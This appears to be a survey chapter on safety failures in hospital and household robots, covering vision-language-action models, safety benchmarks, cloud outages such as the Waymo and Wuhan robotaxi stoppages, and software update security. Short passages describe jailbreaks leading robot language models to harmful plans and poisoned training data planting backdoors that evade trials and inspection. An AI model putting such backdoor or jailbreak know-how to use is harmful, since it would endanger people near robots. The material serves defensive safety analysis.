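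## What can fail in learned perception, planning and control?

A velocity command can reach the wheels on time, from the right program and with a valid signature, and still drive the hospital robot into a patient. The decision layer (L3) sets that velocity, and much of its software now consists of models trained on examples. When such a model produces a bad output, an engineer may find no faulty line of code, because nobody wrote a rule for that situation.

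### From camera image to movement

In a modular pipeline, separate programs handle perception, planning and control. A detector turns each camera image into a list of objects, with a position and a confidence score for each, such as "person, 3.1 metres ahead, 0.62". The next program discards everything below a threshold, perhaps 0.5. The planner marks the remaining objects on a map and searches for a free path, and the controller turns the path into velocities. An engineer can read what passes between these programs and test each one separately. But each program also discards information. If the detector gives a person a score of 0.45, the planner gets no warning that somebody may be there and treats the floor as empty.

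A VLA converts the camera image and the instruction into numbers, processes them together and outputs an action, without the list or the map. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) explains that RT-2 adapted a vision-language model to robots by treating actions as tokens, the units in which such a model writes text. For example, if a robot's hand may move up to 10 centimetres in either direction, a developer can divide that range into 256 steps of about 0.8 millimetres and give each step a token. Other VLAs, such as π0, generate a continuous movement. For an arm, the output is often seven numbers: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper.

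Most VLAs learn at least partly by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the model's parameters *θ* to maximize

Σ log *π*<sub>θ</sub>(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *o*<sub>t</sub>, *x*).

Here *x* is the instruction, *o*<sub>t</sub> is what the cameras and joint sensors registered at time *t*, *a*<sub>t</sub> is what the demonstrator did next, and *π*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability the model gives to that action. The formula has no term for how hard the arm presses, what it brushes against on the way, or whether anyone should carry out the instruction, so the model learns only as much caution as the demonstrators showed.

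### Failures without an attacker

**Missed objects.** A detector may miss the same person in image after image. For example, a patient lying on a low trolley under a grey blanket looks much the same in five images in a row, so the detector may miss her every time until the robot hits the trolley. If a detector missed 5% of the people in its test images and its misses were independent, it would miss the same person five times in a row only once in about 3 million cases. Because misses can be related in this way, developers need to count them per encounter as well as per image.

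**Unfamiliar scenes.** To test VLAs, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, created 10,030 variants of the tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that many developers use. The variants change the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background or the noise in the images. The table gives success rates in per cent and includes two newer models, MCF-Proto from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) and ABot-M0 from *RoboSeed* (2026).

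| Model | Original tasks | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | All variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 15.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 58.8 | 53.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 79.5 | 69.6 |
| MCF-Proto | – | 69.7 | 66.0 | 80.1 | – |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8 | – | – | 83.9 | 80.0 |

Part of OpenVLA-OFT's lead comes from a second camera on the arm's wrist. A version without it succeeded in only 10.4% of the variants in which the main camera had moved. Extra training on more than 20,000 varied runs raised a related version's success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% on those variants, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the arm started in a different position. MCF-Proto does much better when the starting position changes. It describes each movement relative to the scene in view, whereas most models use fixed coordinates.

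Fei and colleagues moved the camera up to twice as far away and as much as 75 degrees around the scene, so the low scores do not mean that a small shift in the camera would disable a robot. But they usually made one change at a time, whereas in a hospital the light, the furniture and the people all change at once. If the effects were independent, a model that kept 90% of its successes in dim light and 60% from a new viewpoint would keep 54% with both changes. Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes typically reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success more than independent effects would.

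**Errors can accumulate during a task.** Suppose a policy makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 steps, and a task takes 400 steps. If the policy always recovers at once, it spends an average of 0.4 steps off course. If it never recovers, it spends about 70 steps off course on average, or about 250 if the task takes 800 steps. A model that has learned only from successful demonstrations may struggle to recover, because it has seen few examples of recovery and each mistake takes it further from the situations it knows. Consistent with this pattern, ABot-M0 succeeded in all 500 runs of LIBERO's object tasks but in only 460 of 500 runs of the long ones, although the long tasks may also be harder in other ways.

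**Omitted preconditions.** A plan can contain every step that the user asked for and leave out one that keeps it safe. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) includes tests of this among its 750 household tasks in a simulated home. It compares nine planner designs, each of which uses a language model to turn an instruction into steps such as "find the cup" and "pick up the cup". In one of the 50 long tasks, the planner has to cook a potato on the stove and later water a houseplant, and it must turn the burner off within two steps of lighting it. With GPT-4, the best design completed 70% of the long tasks safely, while two others completed 28% unsafely. Yin and colleagues credit the best design's memory module, which suggests that the other designs partly lost track of what they had switched on.

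### Do VLAs follow their instructions?

Models in the *LIBERO-Plus* experiments scored 25 percentage points lower on average when the instruction was reworded, the second-smallest drop among the seven kinds of change. The small drop alone cannot show that models tend to ignore instructions completely, which is what Fei and colleagues conclude. *Libra-VLA* (2026) points out that the rewordings keep the meaning, for example by changing "pick up" to "grasp", so a model that understood English perfectly would also score about the same.

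Two further tests provide better evidence. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the object tasks, and its success rate fell markedly only on the long tasks. When they changed the target, for instance from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, its success rate dropped almost to zero. Recordings showed that the arm still tended to go for the old object, which suggests that the model wasn't failing simply because it couldn't grasp the new one.

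OpenVLA-OFT evidently chose its actions mainly from the scene in these tasks. When each training scene comes with only one instruction, a model can succeed without using the words, so training does little to teach it what they add. OpenVLA-OFT might behave differently after training on scenes that allow many tasks. The original OpenVLA lost 50 points when the wording changed, which is hard to explain if it ignored the words altogether. *LIBERO-Plus* therefore does not by itself prove that VLAs in general ignore language. Its results still give the maker of a hospital robot a reason to run the same tests, because a robot that always takes the usual box from the usual shelf will eventually deliver the wrong medicine.

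### "Clean the spill"

A robot can follow its instructions perfectly and still do harm. Suppose a nurse points to a puddle of clear liquid in the corridor and tells a robot with a mop to clean it up. The instruction is legal and easy to understand, but the right response depends on what the liquid is.

| The liquid | What may happen if the robot mops it up | A better response |
|---|---|---|
| Water | The floor stays slippery for a few minutes | Mop, and keep people off the wet floor |
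| Alcohol-based hand rub | A spark from a motor ignites the vapour | Keep away and call staff |
| Bleach-based disinfectant | It reacts with another cleaner in the mop and gives off toxic gas | Keep people away and call staff |
| A cancer drug from a leaking infusion bag | The mop and wheels spread the drug along the ward | Block the corridor and call trained staff |

All four liquids can look the same to a camera. A model with better language skills would not choose better, because neither the sentence nor the image shows which liquid it is. The robot has to find out from another source, such as a label on a nearby bottle, a chemical sensor or the nurse. If 95 of every 100 clear puddles are water, a robot that always mops will be right 95 times, and a developer who looks only at its success rate will see little wrong. A robot that asks about every puddle is safer but annoys the nurses, who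 may learn to answer "water" without looking.

The same gap exists when the robot can identify everything in the scene. Ma and colleagues argue that language leaves out the forces, friction and timing on which physical safety depends. They report that robot arms have used too much force or chosen unstable grips after misinterpreting commands such as "move quickly" or "clear the area". Three kinds of circumstance often decide whether a command is safe:

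- **Geometry.** "Put the box on the shelf" is harmless until the shortest path for the arm passes through the space where a patient is sitting.
- **Load.** A 3-kilogram box puts a torque of about 9 newton-metres on the shoulder joint when the hand is 0.3 metres away, and 26 when the arm reaches out to 0.9 metres. A motor that can supply 20 will hold the box in the first position and drop it in the second.
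- **Company.** Handing over a pair of scissors helps a surgeon and endangers a toddler, although the arm makes the same movement.

These circumstances can also change after the robot has started. A program that checks "put the box on the shelf" only at the beginning will not detect a visitor who leans across the robot's path five seconds later. Ma and colleagues conclude that checking an action once, before execution, is fundamentally insufficient.

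### Why learning to refuse is not enough

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. Feng and colleagues observe that such text-based safeguards do not verify whether an action respects the limits of the robot and its surroundings. A harmless request such as "Clean the spill" can therefore pass the safeguards even if the robot would carry it out unsafely. Ma and colleagues also describe cases in which a model gave a safe verbal response but acted unsafely.

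*SafeAgentBench* shows that whether an agent refuses a hazardous task can depend on the wording. In 300 of its tasks, a detailed instruction asks for something hazardous, such as breaking a vase. Of nine agent designs using GPT-4, the most cautious refused 10% of these tasks, and more than half refused none. For another 100 hazards, Yin and colleagues wrote four versions each, from an abstract "causing harm to property" to a concrete "placing eggs in the microwave and turning it on". The same design refused 48% of the most abstract versions but only 19% of the most concrete. GPT-4 apparently recognized a danger more easily when the instruction named the harm, but people give robots concrete instructions.

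A low rate of completed hazardous tasks can also mislead, because a planner may avoid harm only by planning badly. Yin and colleagues use a model to separate bad planning from awareness of danger. If a planner completes a share *θ* of the safe tasks and notices a danger with probability *α*, it should complete a share *θ*(1 − *α*) of the hazardous tasks that it doesn't refuse. A planner that completes 70% of the safe tasks and 60% of these hazardous ones would have an *α* of about 14%. For every design, bad planning prevented more hazards than refusal and deliberate failure together. The estimate assumes that the safe and hazardous tasks are equally difficult.

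The prompts did not mention safety, so the experiment measured what planners do by default. Its main results come from GPT-4, a 2023 model, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was only slightly more cautious about explicit hazards. Handwritten software carried out the plans, so the results do not cover learned movements. Yin and colleagues also had GPT-4 inspect each step before execution. This stopped some hazardous plans, but it also blocked many safe ones and hardly helped with the long tasks.

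Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HazardArena*, tested robots' movements using pairs of tasks that require nearly the same motion, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. If a robot can do the safe task, its failure to do the hazardous one is more likely due to caution than to lack of skill. They trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the hazardous ones.

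They then repeated the test with π0 on a real Franka arm, using a soft mannequin in place of a baby and harmless substitutes for other dangers. The arm completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones (198 of 500 attempts). The failures were not necessarily refusals. In simulation, π0 completed 33% of the hazardous tasks but reached the point just before the harm in 61%, and it often failed only because of a poor grip or a slight misalignment.

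Chen and colleagues also trained π0 on examples in which the arm approaches the objects and then withdraws. On the real arm, this cut hazardous completions to 2 in 500 and left performance on the safe tasks about the same. Refusal training can work well, then, when it teaches movements as well as words. But the training refusals came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so the result does not show that the arm would refuse an unfamiliar hazard. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs that look and sound almost alike. The robot would also need a safe way to refuse, because an arm that withdraws halfway through moving a hot pan may leave it somewhere more dangerous.

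Chen and colleagues suggest that the arm did not stop because training on actions suppresses or bypasses what the underlying vision-language model had learned about the danger. They point out that a vision-language model they used as a judge recognized every electrical, fire and privacy hazard. However, the judge was a separate model with 32 billion parameters, and it missed every hazard to property, so this is only indirect evidence of what the VLAs' underlying models had learned. A simpler explanation, based on the imitation formula, is that none of the safe demonstrations trained the model to treat a socket differently from a slot.

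### Successful but unsafe

A robot may do damage while carrying out a harmless task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu et al., 2026) re-examined simulated runs of 24 VLA policies, including several from 2026. It counted a run as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, the arm pushed an object not involved in the task more than 5 millimetres, or an object that should stay upright tilted by more than 15 degrees. Fifteen policies succeeded in over 90% of LIBERO's tabletop tasks, but 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. In the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa-365, 38% to 56% of each policy's successful runs broke at least one limit.

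More capable policies were not much safer. In the kitchens, GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 succeeded in 43.1% of its runs and stayed within the limits in 52.0%. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 81.9% and stayed within the limits in 50.1%. Many of the extra successes were therefore unsafe, but they would still count in the robot's favour in a ranking by success rate.

Whether a monitor can intervene in time depends on the kind of violation. A tilted cup usually stayed tilted for dozens of control steps, long enough for another program to react. Excessive force typically lasted one step on the tabletop and up to 200 milliseconds in the kitchen. There was little gradual build-up beforehand, so a monitor that relies on detecting a rising trend would usually respond too late.

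These rates depend on where the researchers set the limits. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke a limit, which may be due to the task or the limit itself. The simulated scenes contain no people, and the simulator calculates brief impacts imprecisely. In a small trial on a real SO-101 arm, Fan and colleagues found that 4 of 26 successful runs (15%) were unsafe, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 34%. Among other benchmarks, *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) covers further dangers, including ambiguous instructions and blocked views, and *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) reports a tension between generalization and safety.

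### Deliberate manipulation

Attackers can cause the same kinds of unsafe action. According to Ma and colleagues, jailbreaks can lead a robot's language model to produce harmful plans that its safety training should have prevented. Feng and colleagues warn that a misleading sign or label can distort both what a robot detects and what it decides to do. Poisoned training data can give a policy a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a particular cue appears and then acts as the attacker intended.

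### What developers can verify inside the layer

In a modular pipeline, developers can compare the detector's list with labelled images and the planner's path with a map. With a VLA, they have to rely more on tests of overall behaviour. Feng and colleagues list uncertainty estimation and the detection of unfamiliar inputs among the defences for perception models. Constrained learning applies to the policy that chooses actions.

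**Uncertainty estimates.** A well-calibrated detector is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. If hitting someone is 10,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, a robot using the detector should stop whenever the probability of a person in its path exceeds 1 in 10,000. To be 95% confident that the detector misses a person in fewer than 1 in 10,000 scenes it rates empty, developers would need to test it on about 30,000 independent scenes with that rating, even if it made no mistakes. The result would apply only to similar scenes. Developers can also train several models and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty, but models trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

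**Out-of-distribution detection.** An out-of-distribution detector compares each input with the training data and raises an alarm if the input is too different. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes and gives a false alarm in 5% of familiar ones. If one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, only about one alarm in 54 is genuine, and a robot that stops at every alarm will be stopped for much of the day. The detector also measures novelty rather than danger. It can flag a harmless new poster on the wall and miss hazards that look familiar, such as a puddle of a cancer drug that looks like water, or the combination of the scissors and the toddler.

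**Constrained learning.** Here developers give the robot a reward for finishing tasks and a separate cost for unsafe events. They look for the policy that

maximizes E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *d*,

where E[*R*] is the average reward per run, E[*C*] the average cost and *d* the permitted limit. In practice, training often subtracts *λC* from the reward and raises the price *λ* for as long as the robot exceeds the limit. Fan and colleagues describe SafeVLA, which trains policies this way in a purpose-built simulator, as one of the first safety-alignment methods for VLAs.

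The constraint covers only events that someone has defined as costs, and it limits only their average. Suppose a hospital permits one hard contact per 100 deliveries, and one delivery in 100 passes a patient in a wheelchair. A robot that makes hard contact with every wheelchair and nothing else meets the limit. A policy may also satisfy the constraint in a simulator but violate it in a real ward, where floors, loads and people differ.

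A related method needs no numerical cost. Fan and colleagues trained the VLA π0.5 on 607 pairs of its own successful runs, one safe and one unsafe, to prefer the safe one. Averaged over three repetitions, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. About one run in eleven still broke a limit. The test used new starting positions but the same family of simulated tasks.

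## What do cloud and edge services add to the risk?

The hospital robot's learned models come from remote servers, and a very large model may never run on the robot itself. The cloud-edge layer (L4) therefore makes the robot depend on other computers in three ways: it waits for their answers, installs their software and sends them data. Removing one dependency leaves the others, so a robot that drives safely without a connection can still install a faulty update, and even if it refuses all updates, it can still leak a map of the wards.

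| Service | Why it runs off the robot | If it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Inference with a large model | The model needs more memory and power than the robot can carry | The robot cannot interpret a new instruction |
| Maps | A blocked corridor that one robot finds concerns them all | The robot drives by an old map |
| Fleet coordination | The dispatcher needs to know every order and every robot's position | Deliveries stop, and two robots may meet in a narrow corridor |
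| Remote assistance | One person can help many robots | A stuck robot stays where it is |
| Training | It needs many processors and data from many robots | Nothing changes that day |
| Updates | The maker can repair every robot without visiting it | Known flaws stay open |

### Waiting for an answer

Suppose a remote model takes 0.4 seconds to answer, including network delay, and each answer contains one second of movement. The robot requests the next batch 0.4 seconds before the current one runs out. By the end of each batch, it is acting on an image 1.4 seconds old, and at 0.8 metres per second it has travelled 1.1 metres since the camera took that image. Longer batches would let the robot keep moving through longer Wi-Fi outages, but the images would be even older. A remote model can therefore choose which box to pick up, but a program on the robot has to detect people.

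The length of each interruption matters as well as the total downtime. A connection that works 99.9% of the time fails for about 43 minutes a month. If those minutes are split into 2,600 one-second gaps, they disrupt the remote control of an arm but hardly affect deliveries. If they come as a single outage, the arm can stay stopped, but a delivery robot waiting for instructions in an elevator holds up patients.

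A server in the hospital's basement would shorten the distance data travels and remove the dependence on the internet, but the robot would still need Wi-Fi, and a power cut could disable both the server and the Wi-Fi. Kurshan, Xie and Franzon (2025), in *3D Guard-Layer*, propose putting the backup inside the machine, on a second chip stacked on the main AI chip. Models on the second chip would watch for attacks and take over if the main model is compromised. They argue that devices now rely mostly on the cloud for such protection, which delays their response. But the stacked chips would probably share power and cooling, so one fault could disable both.

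### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's own account, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some added to the congestion while they waited.

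City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted stoppages rather than cars, since one car can stall several times. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered the emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters found their routes to two fires blocked, one of them at the substation.

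A moderate rise in requests can cause such a backlog. Suppose 20 remote workers each need a minute per request. At 15 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 30, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, the last of them for 15 minutes. The real queue would grow more slowly as cars got stuck, because a waiting car doesn't reach the next dark signal. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation with real figures, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car.

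The power cut darkened traffic signals, which led cars to request help from remote workers, and it may also have stopped some cars from reaching those workers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks, which such cars use to make contact. Waymo attributes the problem to the backlog of requests and does not mention lost connections, so it is unclear how many cars were waiting for an answer and how many could not send a request.

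Police and fire dispatchers had trouble reaching the company too. They called it 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of documents that Fast Company magazine examined. Some of the stalled cars were blocking one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that someone may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

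Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over. It then began sending the whole fleet an update that tells the cars about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but each confirmation was also a check on a doubtful crossing, so Waymo needs evidence that its cars cross safely without that check.

### The Wuhan stoppage

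At around 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan began reporting that Baidu's robotaxis had stopped in the road. Police put the number at more than 100 and blamed a "system malfunction", according to *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of rear-end collisions.

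Two explanations for why the cars stopped have circulated. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, says the cars lost contact with the cloud platform and then followed their "minimal risk" strategy of stopping where they were. Kiến Thức's *200 robotaxi tê liệt giữa đường*, from a Vietnamese site, relays a claim that a Baidu engineer had ordered the cars to stop to collect data, and puts their number at about 200. Neither article names its source. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported in April that Baidu had not yet commented on the cause.

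The two explanations call for different fixes. If the connection failed, the cars needed a better response, such as driving to the next place they could pull over. If an engineer stopped them, the service needed a limit on how many cars one command could affect. In both cases, the trouble began in L4, and the brakes worked as commanded.

The Chinese commentary also describes a draft national standard, completed in June, that would require a driving system to control the car sensibly by itself when its connection is unstable or remote help fails. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that the service was available again in three districts of Wuhan on 3 August, about four months after the stoppage.

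The hospital robot needs a similar rule for lost connections. It could leave any doorway or elevator at low speed, drive to a waiting place marked on its stored map, and stop there. It would need enough onboard perception and planning to cover that distance safely.

### Accepting new software

An update can change the robot's behaviour in any layer, so the robot has to check where each one comes from. The maker computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a private key. The robot recomputes the hash and uses the maker's public key to check the signature. If anyone has altered the file, the check fails and the robot rejects it. *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes robot vacuums whose older software downloaded code without an integrity check, so an attacker could have sent them malicious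 updates.

Old software keeps its valid signature after an update replaces it. Suppose version 7 has a flaw that lets strangers steer the robot, and version 8 fixes it. An attacker who cannot forge a signature could still offer the robot version 7. With rollback protection, the robot refuses any version numbered below a protected counter that can only go up.

However, the maker may have a good reason to go back to the previous version, for example if version 8 makes the robot brake late. Many devices therefore keep two versions in separate storage areas and raise the counter only after the new one has run well for a while. If the battery dies during installation, the old version is also still intact in its own storage area.

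### What a day's trial can find

A genuine update may still be faulty, so makers often install it on a few machines first, a practice called staged release. Suppose a maker has 10,000 robots and tries an update on 100 of them for 24 hours, which gives 2,400 robot-hours. If the update contains a fault that arises once per 1,000 robot-hours on average, the maker can expect 2.4 occurrences, and the probability of seeing none is

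*e*<sup>−2.4</sup> ≈ 0.09.

The trial therefore misses the fault about 9% of the time. A second day of testing would reduce this to less than 1%. If the maker had updated all 10,000 robots at once, the fault would have occurred about 240 times on the first day.

The calculation depends on somebody noticing the fault when it occurs and on the trial resembling normal use. A hundred robots working on a Tuesday may not encounter a fire alarm, weekend staffing or a clock change. The maker can improve the trial by spreading the robots across different hospitals and running it through a weekend.

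A backdoor is much harder to find this way. If its trigger appears by chance once per million robot-hours, the one-day trial has a 99.8% chance of missing it. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the maker would need about 3 million robot-hours, which would take 100 robots more than three years. An attacker could also choose a trigger that never appears by chance, such as a particular pattern on a visitor's badge.

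A faulty update and one with a backdoor could both carry the maker's valid signature, because a signature shows who released the software, not whether it is safe. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports a recall of Waymo cars after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* calls it the company's second recall in two months, after one for a flaw that let cars drive through flooded roads. A single car may rarely encounter a flood or a closed ramp, but a fleet of thousands encounters them often, so a short trial with a few cars could easily miss such faults.

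Staged release also takes time. If an update repairs a flaw that attackers already know about, the rest of the fleet remains exposed during testing. A maker may then reasonably shorten the trial and accept a higher risk of an ordinary fault.

### Data and weights from other people

Feng and colleagues' L4 includes datasets that pool records from different kinds of robot, and the shared models that developers train on them. Developers might start the hospital robot's policy from one company's vision-language model, train it to move using a pooled dataset, and teach it about wards using records from the robot's own fleet. An attacker who can alter any of these sources may be able to influence the policy without needing the maker's signing key.

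Inspection is a weak defence. Suppose 50 of 100,000 demonstrations are poisoned and a reviewer checks 1,000 at random. The reviewer has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the 50, and may not recognize a poisoned one when they see it. Weights are even harder to review than data. An engineer can read the changed lines of an ordinary program, but further training may change millions of numbers whose individual meaning nobody knows. Some file formats for weights can also contain code that runs when the file is loaded, so a format that holds only numbers is safer.

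Developers can at least record provenance, meaning where data and weights came from and what has happened to them since. For each batch of data, the record lists the people and robots that produced it and anyone who later edited it. For each set of weights, it lists the base model, the data and the training program, with a hash of each. If a developer learns that one contractor's demonstrations were poisoned, it can look up which models were trained on them and which robots run those models, then retrain the models without those demonstrations.

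Data with known provenance can still be harmful. An honest contractor may pass on examples that someone else has manipulated, and a hijacked robot in the maker's own fleet can upload false records under its real identity. The provenance record is also useless if the robot loads weights other than those the record describes. The robot therefore has to check the weights' hash every time it loads them, because secure boot usually ends before then.

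### Sending data out

Robots send data to their makers, but a robot's owner may not know what it sends. The data can reveal a fault, such as a failing bearing in a motor that runs hotter each week, and records of near misses can improve the next model.

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre studied the network traffic of Unitree's G1 humanoid in a 2025 paper also titled *Cybersecurity AI*. Within five seconds of starting up, the robot connected to two outside servers. In a ten-minute recording, it sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes every five minutes without notifying its operator. The reports contained the battery state, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and a list of running services. Even without pictures, such data can show when a robot works and how heavily it is loaded.

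The paper calls the G1 a "covert surveillance node", but its evidence doesn't establish that. The robot has cameras, microphones and a lidar, but the researchers write that their limited inspection could not confirm surveillance through these channels. The traffic figures don't settle the question either. A 4.5-kilobyte report every 300 seconds averages 120 bits per second, but the researchers give about a million bits per second for the connection that carried the reports. Unless that figure describes a short burst, most of the traffic was something other than these reports.

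Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which has a commercial interest in robot security. Unitree's account is missing. Piacente reports in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* that the company stopped replying to the researchers after an initial exchange.

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), the longer report on the same robot, states that the program that manages updates over this connection also receives commands. A hospital that blocked the connection to protect its privacy might therefore also stop receiving security updates.

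### The vacuums that could command one another

In 2026 a researcher who calls himself tokay0 took apart a Shark robot vacuum, made by SharkNinja, and found a flaw in its cloud service, according to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026). Like the programs on a ROS 2 robot, the vacuums exchange messages through topics, which are hosted on Amazon's cloud servers. Each vacuum identifies itself with a digital certificate, and a policy on the server determines which topics that certificate can access. The policy should have limited each vacuum to its own topics, but it let any vacuum publish and subscribe to the topics of every Shark device in the same Amazon region.

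After buying two vacuums, tokay0 used the certificate of one to control the other. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that, on models with the necessary hardware, he could also reach the live camera, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. Over 24 hours, he counted the serial numbers of more than 1.5 million vacuums in one region. About 674,000 of them sent a response associated with the feature that carries out commands. He did not take control of those vacuums, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

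A security tester quoted in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) calls the flaw a classic confusion of authentication and authorization. The server checked which vacuum was connecting, but not whether that vacuum was allowed to send commands to another. According to Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, tokay0 first told SharkNinja about the flaw on 1 March. The company fixed it on 20 July, about 20 weeks later and only after he had made it public. SharkNinja says it has "completely addressed" the problem.

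In a similar case, a man who wanted to steer his own DJI Romo vacuum remotely ended up in control of about 7,000 of them around the world (Schneier, 2026, *Hacking a Robot Vacuum*).

Someone can use a stolen map to cause physical harm. It shows a burglar or stalker where the doors and bedrooms are, and they may be able to infer from a log of cleaning times when nobody is home. With the Wi-Fi password, an intruder nearby could also try to reach other devices in the home, such as an electronic lock. In a hospital, a map and a delivery log would show when medicines pass through an empty corridor.

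The robot also uses its map to navigate. If an attacker deleted the forbidden zone at the top of a staircase, a vacuum would have only its downward-facing sensors to keep it from falling. The same change could send a much heavier hospital robot down the stairs towards someone below. The reports on the Shark flaw describe access to maps but no case of anyone altering one. Makers can reduce both dangers by keeping the map on the robot and uploading only what a service needs.

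### Why whole fleets fail together

Suppose each of 100 robots is out of action 1% of the time. If they fail independently, usually no more than one is out at once, and the chance that ten or more are out together is about 1 in 13 million. If they fail only when a shared server does, and the server is down 1% of the time, each robot is as reliable as before, but all 100 stop together for a total of more than seven hours a month. A hospital that looked only at the reliability of each robot would miss this difference and might have too few porters on duty to take over.

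Robots in a fleet can share more than a server. In San Francisco the cars shared a pool of remote workers, the recalled Waymo cars shared a driving fault, and the Shark vacuums shared a permission policy. Adding robots does not reduce the risk here, because each new one has the same weakness and may add load to the same service.

Central control also speeds up repairs. SharkNinja corrected the policy on its servers, so owners didn't have to install anything. A maker can keep that advantage and limit the damage from a mistake by dividing its fleet into groups with separate servers and keys, and by capping the number of robots one command can reach within an hour. Amazon's regions limited the Shark flaw in a similar way, because a certificate worked only within its own region. However, a single region contained more than 1.5 million serial numbers.

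## How does a hazard travel from one layer to another?

An altered map on a cloud server can lead to an injury only if a robot downloads it, the robot's planner chooses a route across a forbidden zone that has been deleted from the map, and the wheels carry the robot down the stairs. Strictly speaking, an error passes from layer to layer, and the hazard arises only when the robot heads for the stairs.

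Feng and colleagues claim that risks seldom stay in one layer, based largely on published experiments in which a fault or an attack did cross into others. Researchers rarely write papers about errors that the next program ignored or corrected. The survey therefore shows that errors can cross each interface, but not how often they do.

### Three chains and five descriptors

The survey presents three example chains as illustrations rather than a complete classification. An analyst describes each chain by its entry point, path, coupling interface and physical consequence, and by how stealthy or persistent the problem is. The coupling interface is the place where one part of the system accepts another part's wrong output as valid. The table does this for the three chains. Its entries on persistence are inferences from the attacks and faults in the previous sections.

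| | False sensor data | Middleware compromise | Contaminated data or updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | L1: a laser pulse reaches the lidar | L2: an unauthorized program joins the DDS network | L4: a manipulated demonstration enters the training data |
| Accidental counterpart | Fog, glare or calibration drift | Lost messages, clock drift | A corrupted or incompatible update |
| Path | Perception reports an object that isn't there, and the planner reacts to it | A false velocity goes directly to the wheels | Training builds a backdoor into the model's weights, and a certain scene triggers it |
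| Coupling interface | The planner accepts the list of objects | The wheel node accepts the velocity | The robot accepts the new weights |
| Physical consequence | Emergency braking for nothing | Motors leave their safe range | An unsafe movement, far from the original manipulation in time and place |
| Stealth or persistence | Often ends with the false signal, unless a map stores the error | Lasts while the program stays connected | Passes ordinary tests and lasts until someone replaces the weights |

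Middleware compromise takes the shortest path because it bypasses the decision software, so improving the planner would not stop it. Contaminated data take the longest path, which gives the maker more opportunities to intervene but makes it harder to trace the accident to its cause.

Feng and colleagues argue that the main risk lies more in broken "contracts" between parts than in vulnerable parts. A contract can concern meaning, time or physics. The hospital robot's detector may mark a wet patch of floor as "empty" because it found no object there, and the planner may then treat "empty" as "safe to drive on". A camera image and a lidar scan may both be accurate but come from different moments. A command to brake at 1 metre per second squared may be correctly formatted but require more grip than the wheels have. In each case, both programs could pass when tested separately.

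### How a small error grows

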